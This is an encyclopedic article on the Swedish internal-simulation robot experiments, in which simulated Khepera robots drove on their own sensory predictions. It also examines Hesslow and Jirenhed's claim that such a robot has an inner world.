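# Robots that move on their own predictions: the internal simulation experiments of Hesslow, Ziemke and Jirenhed

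## The simulation hypothesis and the first robots, 2001

The internal simulation experiments are a small group of studies in robotics and cognitive science, begun in Sweden in 2001, in which a simulated robot had to steer by sensor readings it had predicted itself. Germund Hesslow, a neurophysiologist and philosopher at Lund University, supplied the theory. Dan-Anders Jirenhed, a student at Linköping, did the experiments as a master's project at the University of Skövde, where the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke supervised it. They wanted to answer an old question in psychology, which is how an animal can act sensibly when it cannot sense what lies ahead.

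The Edinburgh psychologists David Lee and James Thomson (spelled "Thompson" in the robot papers) let people look round a room and then had them walk to marks on the floor, avoid obstacles and throw things at targets without looking. People did these tasks almost as accurately as with their eyes open. In earlier experiments, reported in *Maps, Programs and the Visual Control of Locomotion* (1977), Thomson found that people could walk accurately without sight for at least 21 metres, but could rely on what they had seen for only about eight seconds.

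Rats do something comparable. When they have wandered through a maze for several trials without finding food, and food then appears at one spot, they soon head for it and avoid the dead ends as reliably as rats that found food from the start, even though they had no obvious reason to learn their way around earlier. Psychologists call this latent learning, and the American psychologist Edward Tolman made it famous in 1948 by suggesting that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze.

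Thomson also used a map to explain his walkers' behaviour, and cognitive scientists came to take the word fairly literally, to mean that the animal stores a model of its surroundings and consults it when needed. It is doubtful that Tolman meant this. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that the map was a metaphor for causal relationships and that Tolman never proposed a picture in the rat's head. From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the whole approach. He built robots without maps, whose sensors drove their motors more or less directly, and summed up his reasoning with the slogan "The world is its own best model." Such robots did well at many tasks, but a machine that only reacts has nothing to react to when its sensors provide no input. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) point out in *Internal simulation of perception* that a blindfolded walker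 is in exactly this situation.

Hesslow's proposal falls somewhere between the two. It gives the animal a way of going on without its senses, but no map.

### Thinking as unfinished action

The simulation hypothesis, which Hesslow later called the simulation theory, is the claim that thinking is simulated interaction with the world, carried out by the brain's ordinary systems for moving and perceiving. Hesslow first published it in 1994 and traces its component ideas to the philosophers David Hume and Alexander Bain. *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) gives the fullest statement of the theory and divides it into three assumptions.

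The first is covert behaviour, in which the brain can go through the early stages of an action without moving the muscles. In brain measurements that Ingvar and Philipsson published in 1977, activity rose towards the front of the frontal lobes both in people who imagined moving a hand and in people who moved one. Only the real movement activated the primary motor cortex, the last cortical area before the muscles.

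The brain can also simulate perception by setting off activity in its sensory areas that resembles the activity an outside stimulus would cause. When Davidson and Schwartz asked people to imagine flashes of light, activity increased in the visual cortex, and when the same people imagined a touch on the arm, activity increased in the region that receives sensation from the arm.

Anticipation links the other two. A prepared or performed action triggers the sensory activity it usually leads to. Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for this step and relies on indirect evidence. For instance, people judge more accurately how far a full glass can tilt before it spills if they imagine tilting it themselves.

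How the pieces fit together is easiest to follow along a chain of letters that Hesslow and colleagues use in several papers. Take somebody walking down a corridor towards a door. The situation in front of the walker, S, causes activity in the sensory parts of the brain, s. This triggers the preparation of a movement, r, and the preparation leads to the movement itself, R, which is a step forward. The step changes the situation. The door is now nearer, and this new situation is S′. It causes new sensory activity, s′, which triggers the next preparation, r′, and so on:

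S → s → r → R → S′ → s′ → r′ → R′ …

Between r and s′ the chain runs through the outside world, by way of legs, floor, light and eyes. But what happens out there is fairly regular, since a step forward nearly always makes the door look bigger. Hesslow's suggestion is that the brain picks up the regularity as a plain association, in the way that it associates a bell with food. After enough steps down enough corridors, r can call up s′ directly, with no need for R or S′. The chain then closes inside the brain:

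S → s → r → s′ → r′ → s″ → r″ …

Only the first step in the chain needs a stimulus from the outside world. After that, each simulated perception acts as the stimulus for the next prepared movement, and each prepared movement evokes the next simulated perception. In principle, this can go on indefinitely.

Hesslow uses the idea to explain an experiment by Tolman and Gleitman without assuming that rats consult a map, although the result looks at first like strong evidence that they do. A rat explored a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right, and found food in both. The experimenters then gave it electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rat went straight to the right, even though nothing bad had ever happened to it on the left. On Hesslow's account, the rat begins to prepare a left turn at the junction. This preparation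 calls up the sight of the dark box, which triggers the fear the rat acquired in the dark chamber, and the fear suppresses the turn.

Hesslow deliberately keeps the words "representation" and "internal model" out of the simulation hypothesis, objecting mainly that they explain little. Hesslow accepts an internal model if it is just a set of connection strengths that happens to give the right outputs, but thinks the phrase tends to suggest more explanatory power than it has. The absence of such models was also presented as a strength of the robot work. *The Nomination for Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in a Mobile Robot*, Ziemke's letter proposing Jirenhed's thesis for a Swedish prize, describes the work as an experimental test of a "non-representational" explanation.

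### What earlier robots had left open

A robot can have all the parts of the chain in a very simple form. Its sensor readings correspond to s, its motor commands to r, and its prediction of the next sensor readings to s′. If the predictions are good enough, the robot should be able to carry on with its sensors disconnected and the predictions fed back in their place. This was the plan in 2001. Two earlier groups had come close to this experiment but had not tried it.

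In *Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle* (1993), Meeden, McGraw and Blank described a modified toy car that moved around a two-by-four-foot box with a lamp in one corner. The car was controlled by a small neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and passes a number on. In a feed-forward network, the output depends only on the current input. Meeden and colleagues mostly used a recurrent network, which has a short memory because extra "context" units hold a copy of the middle, or hidden, layer's activity from one step earlier.

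They also trained some networks to predict the next sensor readings. In a simulated version of the car, networks with this extra training spent 13.75% of their time receiving punishment signals for hitting walls or standing still, against 21.88% for networks without it. The runs varied a lot, and the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled their four kinds of network into two groups, with and without prediction. Still, learning to predict seemed to help a robot learn to move. Meeden and colleagues did not report how accurate the predictions were, or what would happen if the car had to use them in place of real sensor readings.

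In *Learning to perceive the world as articulated*, Tani and Nolfi (1999) had a simulated robot travel through two rooms joined by a door while five small recurrent networks competed to predict what its range sensors and motors would register next. By the end, one network predicted best along straight walls, another at left-hand corners, another at right-hand corners and a fourth at T-junctions, though nobody had programmed these categories in. A second tier of five networks, which predicted the sequence of winners in the first tier, developed one specialist for each room in four runs out of five.

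Tani and Nolfi also connected the outputs of the second-tier networks back to their own inputs and ran them without the robot, which they likened to mental rehearsal. The two room specialists went through patterns of activity similar to those they had shown during the real journey. This was already a fairly stable closed loop of predictions, but it ran offline. A separate collision-avoidance program did all the steering, so the robot's safety never depended on whether the rehearsed patterns were accurate.

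### Three experiments in two mazes

In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) aimed to have a robot use its own sensory predictions as input while it was moving. They used the Khepera, a round research robot about 55 mm across, with two independently driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. The sensors also have a range of about 55 mm, so they detect a wall only when the robot is within roughly one body-width of it. The researchers did all the runs in a simulator based on measurements from a real Khepera, using two corridor mazes they named the "h-world" and the "T-world" after their shapes.

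The controller was a recurrent network much like Meeden's. It had eight sensor inputs, three hidden units, three context units and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. Each time step was one cycle of reading the inputs, computing and setting the wheel speeds.

Jirenhed and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find good connection weights. The algorithm scores many networks on the task, copies the best with random changes to their weights, and repeats. Each generation had 150 networks, the algorithm copied the best 30 to make the next one, and the process ran for 500 generations. In the first experiment, the score, or fitness, rose when a robot drove fast and straight and kept clear of obstacles. The researchers chose evolution because Meeden had found that it worked better than the usual error-correcting methods when feedback on performance came only after a delay.

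The first experiment checked that the set-up worked and did not involve prediction. The check succeeded in both mazes, where robots that could follow the corridors without collisions appeared in fewer than 100 generations.

For the second experiment, the researchers added eight outputs to the network, one to predict each sensor's reading at the next time step. Selecting for prediction alone could favor robots that did not move, since a robot standing still in front of a wall can predict its sensors perfectly. The researchers therefore selected in two rounds, taking the 60 networks in each generation that moved best and then the 30 of those that predicted best.

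The resulting robots still got through the mazes, though a little less smoothly, and they predicted some of their sensors quite well. Which sensors they predicted well depended on how they drove. A robot from the T-world kept to the corridor by more or less balancing the readings of its leftmost and rightmost sensors. It predicted those two sensors and one next to them fairly accurately, but did badly on the rest most of the time. A robot from the h-world followed the wall on its right. It predicted constant full activation for its rightmost sensor, which was correct most of the time because the wall was nearly always there. It failed completely to predict three sensors that became active less often but played a part in its turns.

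The third experiment involved no further evolution. Jirenhed and colleagues took the 20 best predictors from each maze and let each robot drive with working sensors for 200 time steps in the T-world or 250 in the h-world, so that its context units could settle. The robot then made a blind run of 10 time steps, in which the network received its own previous prediction in place of the sensor readings while its outputs still drove the wheels in the actual maze. Each robot made five blind runs, with 40 steps of working sensors between them.

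The blind runs are a partial test of Hesslow's hypothesis. The robot replaced perception with input it generated itself, but it did not suppress its movements, so covert behaviour played no role. In the letters of the chain, r still led to R, but the new situation S′ could not reach the network. The robot is comparable to Lee and Thomson's walkers, who also really walked, rather than to someone sitting in a chair and thinking about a walk. The runs do bear on anticipation, the assumption for which Hesslow had the least direct evidence.

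The robots did poorly, though it is hard to say how poorly overall because the paper shows only one representative robot from each maze and gives no tally for all forty. These two robots hit a wall only once in ten blind runs, but each run lasted just 10 time steps and both robots came close to the walls. In most cases they did not start a turn when they should have. Ziemke and colleagues later examined one robot's runs in more detail and found that it twice began its turn too late or not at all, once turned the wrong way, and once correctly continued a turn.

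### Why the robots missed their turns

The hidden units and the wheel speeds kept changing during the blind runs, so the networks were not simply repeating the last command until the sensors came back. The trouble was that they had learned to predict the side sensors reasonably well, which were active for long stretches beside a wall, but usually failed to predict when the front sensors would become active, which happens when the robot is approaching a wall and has to turn.

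Ziemke and colleagues trace this to the combination of the sensors' short range and how the networks were scored. A front sensor that responds only within 55 mm is inactive for most of a trip. Correctly predicting its rare activity therefore adds little to a network's total score, and a network can score nearly as well by predicting that the next reading will match the current one.

An example with invented numbers shows how scoring by accuracy can favour a network that never predicts a change. Suppose that a corridor takes 25 time steps, that the front sensor is off for the first 23 and on for the last two, and that the robot then turns into an identical corridor. A network that always predicts "no change" makes two mistakes per corridor, one when the sensor switches on and one when it switches off, so it is right 92% of the time. A second network predicts the wall, but two steps too soon.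 It wrongly predicts "on" twice and then "off" twice, which lowers its score to 84%, so selection by accuracy would discard it and keep the first network.

The ranking of the two networks reverses when the sensor is disconnected halfway down the corridor. The second network could at least produce a turn, though somewhat early. The first receives "off", predicts "off" and takes that prediction as its next input, so it keeps predicting "off" for as long as the blind run lasts. The 8% of steps it used to get wrong included the one that mattered, and without the sensor it gets no signal from the wall to correct that error.

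The example also shows that the selection procedure had not favoured networks that could do what a blind run required. During evolution, a network only had to predict one step ahead, starting each time from true sensor readings. In a blind run, it had to build each prediction on the last one. Ziemke and colleagues considered giving the front sensors more weight in the score, or giving extra credit for predicting changes. Either might have helped, but they disliked both because they would have had to set the weights by hand.

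Jirenhed and colleagues also suspected that three hidden units may have been too few to produce the necessary internal activity. They thought the comparison with human walkers was unfair in one respect, because Lee and Thomson's subjects had seen the entire room before closing their eyes, whereas the Khepera never detected anything farther away than its own width. They did not test either suspicion separately in 2001.

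They concluded that the result could not count as evidence for or against the simulation hypothesis. This seems right, because the hypothesis concerns what an animal could do with good anticipation, and these robots never anticipated well. But it is unclear what kind of failure would have counted against the hypothesis, since a failure in a network this small can always be blamed on something else. That autumn, Jirenhed returned to the simulator with a longer-range sensor and a different training goal.

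## The robots that completed a blind lap, 2001 to 2005

Jirenhed ran the second series in the autumn of 2001, by then as an employee of the computer science department at Skövde. The results first appeared in a 2002 technical report, *Blind adaptive behavior based on internal simulation of perception*, and then in a February 2005 journal paper in which Ziemke and colleagues also look back on the first series. Both publications describe the same work. Later authors mostly cite the journal paper, but Hesslow (2012) credits the runs to "Ziemke et al. (2002)" in his lecture slides, *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*.

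The aim was still to have a simulated Khepera drive on self-generated input while its wheels turned. Almost everything else was different.

### A new sensor and a simpler track

Jirenhed then gave the robot a simulated "rod sensor" that covered about 30 degrees and reached about 30 cm, more than five times as far as the old infrared sensors. It registered colour only as black or white, and measured how close an object was on a scale from 0 (at the limit of its range) to 1 (touching). The controller received these readings as ten numbers, which changed gradually over many time steps as the robot drove towards a rod, whereas the old front sensors had jumped from inactive to active shortly before a collision.

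The track was a square of four corridors, with an upright rod outside the end of each. The walls were lower than the sensor, so the robot could not detect them and had to avoid them by steering in relation to the rods.

The controller consisted of two feed-forward networks. The sensorimotor module turned the ten sensor values into two wheel speeds through five hidden units. The prediction module took the ten sensor values and the two wheel speeds and predicted the sensor values at the next time step through ten hidden units. In Hesslow's chain, the sensorimotor module covers the step from s to r, and the prediction module covers the step from r to s′. While the sensor worked, the sensorimotor module alone drove the robot. In a blind run, the prediction module's output replaced the sensor values at every step.

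Jirenhed also tried recurrent networks and versions with fewer inputs and hidden units. The feed-forward pair did best.

### A score for driving

Both modules came out of an evolutionary algorithm with 200 networks per generation and at least 10,000 generations, compared with 500 in the first series. At each time step a network earned

f = vl + vr − |vl − vr|

where vl and vr are the speeds of the left and right wheels. A speed of 1 means full speed forward, 0.5 means standing still and 0 means full speed backward. The vertical bars mean that the difference between the wheels counts as a positive number, whichever wheel is faster.

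A robot that drives straight ahead at full speed gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A robot that stands still gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. A robot that spins on the spot, with one wheel at full speed forward and the other at full speed backward, gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The result is always twice the lower wheel value, so a sharp bend reduces it much more than a gentle one. With the wheels at 1 and 0.8, the robot gets 1.6.

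The formula has no term for walls, but hitting one ended the trial, so the robot could earn no more points in it. The final score was the sum of the points from every time step in ten trials, each started from a different random position.

The sensorimotor module came first and learned to drive with the sensor working. Jirenhed then evolved the prediction module to go with it, using the same formula. In the first series, Jirenhed and colleagues had selected networks for the accuracy of their predictions. The main change was that a prediction module's score now depended on how well the robot drove during blind runs, with no comparison between predicted and real values. A module could score highly with ten numbers that no rod would ever cause, provided the sensorimotor module turned them into good driving.

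This removed the reward for never predicting a change, because a robot whose network kept predicting no wall ahead would now drive into the end of the first corridor and score poorly.

Evolving both modules together produced no positive results, and Ziemke and colleagues could not explain why. They had expected this method to work best, because it should favour driving that is easy to predict. They instead evolved the sensorimotor module first, without regard to whether its input could be predicted, so success depended partly on luck. Some of these modules steered the robot straight at the rod and then turned it sharply, and no prediction module ever succeeded with them. The ones that worked took corners smoothly, probably because a sharp turn changes the robot's heading more at each time step, so a timing error of one step does more damage.

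The two series are hard to compare because the second had a different sensor, a simpler track, a different network, a different score and at least twenty times as many generations. Ziemke and colleagues tried other networks and training schedules, but did not vary the other factors one at a time. The new scoring probably mattered a great deal, because the old scoring had an obvious flaw, but the experiment does not show that the new scoring would have been enough with the old sensors in the old mazes.

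### One lap without the sensor

In the main example, the robot first drives clockwise round the square with its sensor working. It then drives a second lap on self-generated input alone. The blind lap lasts more than 100 time steps, and the robot makes all four turns at the right moment without touching a wall. The two paths are hard to tell apart when plotted together.

The blind runs of the first series had lasted only ten time steps. The new lap probably took a little over ten seconds, compared with about eight for Thomson's walkers. This estimate assumes a time step of 0.1 second, the length given by Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke, who used the same simulator for a study in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005). Jirenhed's steps may have been a different length.

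In their abstract, Ziemke and colleagues write that the robot could in some cases go on for "hundreds of time steps", which would mean at least two laps. Even with the best networks, many blind runs eventually ended in a collision. Ziemke and colleagues describe individual examples but give no success rate, so it is impossible to say how often the robot completed a blind lap.

Ziemke and colleagues looked closely at one of the failures, in which the robot turned right too early at the first corner and would have hit the wall. When they removed the walls and rods and let the same network drive blind again, it traced the square quite accurately, apart from the timing and angle of that first turn. Such a network could easily have been discarded during scoring, because a crash at the first corner would have ended its trial. The researchers suggested that future robots should get a chance to recover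 from a bump, as a blindfolded person can correct course after brushing against a wall.

### Why the self-generated input looked wrong

The robot did almost the same thing on both laps. But when the researchers compared the ten input values from the two laps, they were surprised to find that the self-generated values did not look like the sensor's. None of the prediction modules they evolved produced input that resembled the real input on the surface.

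To find out how different numbers could produce the same lap, the researchers traced the activity of the five hidden units in the sensorimotor module. With the sensor working, a unit labelled h2 did most of the switching between driving straight and turning. While a rod is in view, h2 is active, and its very strong positive connection to the right wheel keeps that wheel up to speed with the left. Towards the end of a corridor, the robot is already swinging to the right, and the rod drops out of its 30-degree field of view. This deactivates h2, the right wheel slows down, and the robot turns right for five time steps.

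On the blind lap, h2 was fully active throughout and played no part in the turns. Two other units, h1 and h3, controlled them. Both have strong inhibitory connections to the right wheel, so their activity slows it down. The turn took four time steps instead of five, but the path was nearly the same.

This is possible because many input patterns lead to the same wheel speeds. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each with a connection weight of 1, responds the same way to 0.9 and 0.1 as to 0.5 and 0.5. The sensorimotor module has ten inputs and only two outputs, so requiring a particular pair of wheel speeds puts only two conditions on ten numbers, and many combinations can meet them. The algorithm did not favor the combination that a real rod would have caused, because that combination earned no extra points.

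There is also a reason why the blind robot could not have copied the real input exactly. For several time steps in each turn, no rod is in view and all ten sensor values stay at the same low level. Then the next rod appears and the values start to rise, one after another. A robot with a working sensor only has to keep turning until this happens. A blind robot has to produce the change itself, and two feed-forward modules cannot do that from a pattern that stays the same. The wheel speeds depend only on the current ten values, and the next ten values depend only on the current ones and the wheel speeds. If x(t) stands for the ten values at time step t, and F for the two modules working together, then

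x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

Each pattern always has the same successor. In an exact copy of the real input, the "no rod" pattern would have to follow itself at least once. But then it would follow itself forever, and the robot would never come out of its turn.

To avoid this, the self-generated values have to keep changing even when a real sensor's readings would stay the same. In the example robot, four of the ten inputs changed continuously where the real ones changed abruptly. Ziemke and colleagues concluded that these values served as a short-term memory of how many steps the robot had taken. The robot needed this count to time its turns because it had no outside sign that it had reached a corner.

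Neither module has a memory of its own, so when the sensor is working, the robot reacts only to what is in front of it. In a blind run, the output of one module becomes the input of both at the next step. This loop can carry information to later steps, which gives the robot a memory it lacks when it can see.

The argument rules out only an exact copy. A network might have kept count through tiny differences between patterns that otherwise looked like the real ones, but no part of the score rewarded this. In *Representation as Internal Simulation*, Svensson, Morse and Ziemke (2009) also suggest memory as a possible explanation, because a later robot whose network retained traces of roughly the last 20 time steps did generate input that closely matched its sensor readings.

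### Simulated perception or a learned rhythm

If the self-generated values served as a counter, the robot may have learned only to take a certain number of steps straight ahead and then a certain number to the right, a rhythm that fit the one track it knew. In that case, perhaps it was not simulating perception.

A rhythm would certainly be enough. A machine could store a single number that starts at 0, grows by 0.04 at every time step, and resets to 0 when it would reach 1. If the machine drives straight ahead while the number is below 0.84 and turns right otherwise, it takes 21 steps straight ahead and then four steps turning, and completes a square after 100 steps. These numbers are invented, but they make the lap about as long as the robot's. Since all four corridors are the same, the machine doesn't need to keep track of which one it is in.

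The run without walls fits this explanation well. Ziemke and colleagues took it to mean that the network could still simulate the shape of its environment, "or its own trajectory in it", and simulating a trajectory is very close to repeating a rhythm. A machine that repeats a fixed sequence of movements will trace the same figure wherever it starts, and a mistake at the first corner will only shift or tilt the rest.

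Ziemke and colleagues had a partial answer to this. The sensorimotor module had evolved with real sensor input, so the prediction module had to produce values to which the sensorimotor module already responded with the right movements. They argued that the predictions therefore had to capture some properties of the real perceptions. This sets the robot apart from the imaginary machine, which cannot perceive anything. But the constraint is loose, because the self-generated values only had to have the right effect on two wheels, and did not have to do so through the same hidden units.

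They also suggested that the likeness might lie deeper in the network. People who picture a room with their eyes closed do not see it with their eyes, so the robot's equivalent of a perception might be in the hidden units rather than the input. The hidden units behaved more similarly on the two laps than the inputs did, and the activity of h1 and h3 on the blind lap could be seen as a rough approximation of their activity on the first. But Ziemke and colleagues acknowledge that some similarity was to be expected, because the hidden units had to produce similar wheel speeds both times. And h2, the unit that mattered most for turning when the robot could see, behaved quite differently on the blind lap. The researchers ask, without answering, whether it makes sense to call such patterns perceptions.

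Ziemke had a firmer view by 2009, when he, Svensson and colleagues wrote that the robot "did not actually simulate the sensory input", even though it got round the track. They proposed two criteria for simulation. The stricter one requires internally generated states to be similar to those that occur in normal interaction with the world. The weaker one requires only that the same mechanisms be at work in simulation and normal interaction. The 2005 robot fails the stricter criterion, at least for its input, but meets the weaker one because the same sensorimotor module steered it on both laps.

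Other researchers doubt that similarity is the right test. *Finding Your Way from the Bed to the Kitchen* (2016) describes the rival view that a simulation should be judged by whether it supports successful behaviour. Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which self-generated states did not need to match sensory states in detail and might instead encode information related to movement. The blind lap was a success by this standard, but so would be the imaginary machine with its single number, so the standard does not help decide between simulation and rhythm.

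The robot's behavior is probably best described as a learned rhythm that runs through its ordinary machinery for perceiving and acting. This falls short of the simulation hypothesis, because Hesslow assumes that simulated perception resembles the activity a real stimulus would cause. It still shows that a robot can use each prediction as input for the next for more than 100 steps without losing its way.

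Disconnecting the sensor at different points along a corridor could have shown whether the robot used its last real sensor reading. A robot that did could still turn on time, while one that always started the same count from the beginning would turn too late. Ziemke and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### What the experiment left untested

They did not try the blind robot on a new layout either. Lee and Thomson's walkers had only looked round the room beforehand, whereas the robot's timing depended on connection weights that had evolved over thousands of generations on a single track. With its sensor working, the robot might have coped with corridors a third longer, since it could react to the rods. Without the sensor, it would presumably have turned at the usual moment and hit a wall. In the AISB proceedings, Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke concede that the successful simulations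 were limited to a square with four identical corridors.

Each corridor ended in a right turn, which was the only way to go, so the robot never had to choose between routes. The blind lap did not require it to anticipate where one turn leads and then take the other, as Hesslow's rat does at the T-junction.

All the runs took place in a simulator. A blind lap would be harder for a physical robot, because its wheels can slip and it can't detect this without a sensor. Small errors also add up. If each of the four turns came out three degrees short, the robot would be 12 degrees off course after one lap, with no sensor input to correct its heading.

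Finally, the second series, like the first, did not test covert behaviour, because the wheels turned throughout. The prediction module receives the wheel speeds that the sensorimotor module sets, not the resulting movement, so switching off the motors would have made no difference to the network. But someone would have had to switch them off, because the robot had no means of preparing a movement and then holding it back.

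## The claim that the robot has an inner world, 2007 to 2012

Both robot papers had listed "inner world" among their keywords. In 2007, Hesslow and Jirenhed, writing without Ziemke, argued that the robot actually had one.

An inner world, in Hesslow's sense, is the apparent ability to perceive and act when no matching stimulus or movement is present. People seem to use this ability when they close their eyes and walk through the house they grew up in. Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007), in *The inner world of a simple robot*, treated it as a critical feature of consciousness and asked whether the robot had it too. The paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. That November, they brought a second version, *Must Robots be Zombies?* (2007), to a symposium in Arlington, Virginia. A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves just like a conscious person but experiences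 nothing. The organiser, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2007), lists the paper as *Must Machines be Zombies?*

### The argument in four steps

The two versions share the same core:

1. In humans, the appearance of an inner world comes from the brain's ability to simulate behaviour and perception.
2. The robot can simulate perception.
3. The robot therefore has at least the core of an inner world, in the same sense as humans.
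4. Extending the robot until this description seems natural would require no new principle.

In their journal article, Hesslow and Jirenhed make a "prima facie case", one that holds unless someone rebuts it, and then discuss objections. They conclude that improvements to the robot would make it "intuitively reasonable" to ascribe an inner world to it. This is a fairly modest claim, about how people could describe a better robot.

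For the symposium, they wrote that the core of an inner world was "already present" in the simple robot. They also claimed that "this robot, or one that has been extended in various ways", has "subjective experience in the same sense as humans". The "or" leaves it unclear whether they mean the existing robot or only an extended one. The claim also goes beyond their argument, because they call an inner world a prerequisite for consciousness, and a robot could meet a prerequisite without being conscious.

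There is a smaller gap between the first two steps, because the first covers simulated behaviour and simulated perception, and the second covers only perception. In the 2012 review, Hesslow describes the inner world as something like acting and perceiving "without actually interacting with the external world". The blind robot, however, was rolling down a corridor the whole time, though switching off its motors would easily close this gap.

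The fourth step resembles Hesslow's view of evolution. Human brains are built on the same plan as those of other mammals, so Hesslow argues that thinking must come from circuits that evolved for moving around and finding shelter, mates and food. Animals may differ in how fast or precisely they form associations, but only in degree. On this view, a robot with the right mechanism is already on the same scale as people. But that doesn't tell us where on the scale an inner world begins, because systems built from the same parts can have different abilities. For example, a pocket calculator uses the same kind of transistors as a chess computer but can't play chess.

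### A robot that could draw what it imagined

In the 2012 lecture, Hesslow raises two objections to the claim. The first is that the robot's activity is merely a causal chain, since in a blind lap each calculation causes the next, like falling dominoes. The second is that if the ten self-generated values count as an inner world, it is unclear why other events inside a machine, such as the turning of cogs in a clock, don't count as well.

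Hesslow answers by imagining a more capable robot. It could respond differently to different inputs and respond to the same input in many ways, such as by describing an obstacle in words or drawing it. It could do the same when the input was simulated.

Whether the robot has an inner world depends on Hesslow's view of seeing. Someone who sees a red ball prepares several responses at once, such as saying "red", saying "ball", kicking it, catching it or pointing at it. Only one response is completed, but the unfinished ones also evoke simulated perceptions, which is why the person can later report having thought about kicking the ball. Hesslow asks when this thought became conscious and replies, "It didn't!" His account includes only responses and the simulated perceptions they evoke, with no separate moment of awareness.

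This is a reasonable answer to the second objection. Activity that can lead to a word, a drawing or a kick has more in common with seeing than the motion of a cog does, because a cog can only turn the next cog. Hesslow could answer the first objection by accepting that the robot is a causal chain and saying that people are too, with many more branches.

But the answer does not apply to the robot that Hesslow and Jirenhed had. The 2005 robot meets the first condition, since it drove straight on some inputs and turned on others. It fails the second because it could only set the speeds of two wheels, and it always set them the same way for the same input. The lecture therefore supports the journal paper's conclusion about an improved robot, but not the bolder reading of the symposium paper.

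At the end of the lecture, Hesslow also gives a much looser test, by which robots can have inner worlds if their "brains" can generate their own input. The 2005 robot passes, but so does a machine that drives round a square by counting its own steps, which nobody would credit with an inner world.

The extension may also be harder than it sounds. If a wheel is controlled by a unit that adds two inputs, it turns the same way whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. But a drawing arm controlled by a unit that subtracts the second input from the first would get 0.8 from the first pair and 0 from the second. So a robot with such an arm could round a corner perfectly while drawing something that wasn't there.

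To draw correctly as well, the robot would need self-generated input that matched the real input in every respect that affected the drawing. Each further response would add more respects in which the two had to match. If the responses were weighted sums of the ten inputs, ten independent responses would fix all ten values, and the self-generated input would have to be an exact copy of the sensor's. The 2005 robot could not produce such a copy because neither of its modules had a memory. It would therefore need a memory as well as an arm and a pencil, though adding one might not count as a new principle, since recurrent networks were already common.

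### Seeing without an inner object

Hesslow's theory also offers an answer to an old puzzle about mental objects. Someone who imagines a tree seems to see something, but there is no tree in the head, and it is hard to say what a purely mental tree could be made of.

Hesslow replies that a thing doesn't have to exist to be visible. We see people on television and in mirrors, and nobody concludes that "mental" people are inside the set or behind the glass. The screen and the mirror send light to the eye in patterns much like those real people would cause. In the same way, one part of the brain can set off activity in the visual cortex that resembles the activity a real tree would cause. In the lecture, Hesslow leads up to the imagined tree with the example of phantom pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have.

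This removes the need for an inner object. It should also remove the need for an inner viewer, because Hesslow holds that seeing the tree consists of sensory activity and the responses it prepares. The explanation then depends mainly on resemblance, just as a mirror works because the light it reflects is like the light from a person.

The robot fits this account badly. On its blind lap, it ran on input that Ziemke and colleagues described as "not particularly similar to the actual sensory values". It was more like a person who has learned to wave whenever a meaningless flicker in a mirror changes. The person may wave at the right moments, but we would not say that they see a face.

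So the second step of the argument is doubtful. Hesslow and Jirenhed could defend it by pointing out that the same sensorimotor module steered the robot on both laps, but they would then rely on shared machinery and give up the resemblance that explains mental objects. In 2005, they and Ziemke had left open whether it made sense to call the robot's internal patterns perceptions. Two years later, in the journal abstract, they described the robot as one "in which perception can be simulated".

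Hesslow treats the 2001 experiments similarly in his 2012 review, where he argues that neither animals nor people necessarily need a map in the head. He gives the example of student nurses who found their way round a complex hospital without having formed an overview of it in two years. Associations may be enough. If an animal has learned that one movement takes it from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c*, it can simulate both and predict that it will end up at *c*. Hesslow then cites the 2001 and 2005 papers as demonstrations that anticipation can enable robots to navigate in a simple environment.

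This is fair for the 2005 paper if the simple environment is the one square track. It is wrong for the 2001 paper, in which Jirenhed and colleagues reported that "only the first two experiments give positive results". The blind runs were in the third experiment, so these robots navigated successfully only with their sensors on.

### Whether the robot experiences anything

Even a robot with perfect predictions might experience nothing. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, Gamez (2008) classes this robot among machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, in this case imagination. He treats machines that have experiences as a separate category and sees no necessary connection between the two. A computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. Gamez's review went online in June 2007, so it was not a reply to the symposium paper, but it gives a reason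 to reject that paper's boldest claim.

Hesslow has a partial answer to the gold example. In the simulation theory, a simulated perception is the ordinary perceptual machinery working without an outside stimulus, rather than a model of perceiving, and the robot did use its ordinary sensorimotor module on the blind lap. But if the robot experienced nothing while its sensor was working, running the same module without the sensor would not add an experience. Neither series of experiments provides evidence about whether the robot experienced anything while its sensor was working.

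The more general objection is that any function could in principle be carried out without experience. In *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness*, Torrance traces a classic version to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a huge population performing the computations of a mind. Each person would have experiences, but it is hard to believe that the computation as a whole would have experiences of its own.

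The robot's network is small enough for one person to do its calculations with a pocket calculator. If every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, the two modules have 280 connections in total, and each requires one multiplication per time step. A blind lap of 100 steps therefore takes 28,000 multiplications. At five seconds each, the person could finish in about 39 hours, sending the wheel speeds to the robot along the way. The calculations would be the same as the network's, but few people would think that a corridor had appeared to anyone.

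Torrance describes three common replies to such arguments. Some researchers reject the idea of felt experience as confused, others explain it as a kind of cognitive process, and others leave the question open and claim only that a machine can have the functions of consciousness. Hesslow's reply in the 2012 review is between the second and the third. He addresses the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem", the question of why physical processing should give rise to an inner life at all. Hesslow answers that the appearance of an inner world is an "unavoidable consequence" of simulation, but concedes that Chalmers elsewhere seems to mean more than this.

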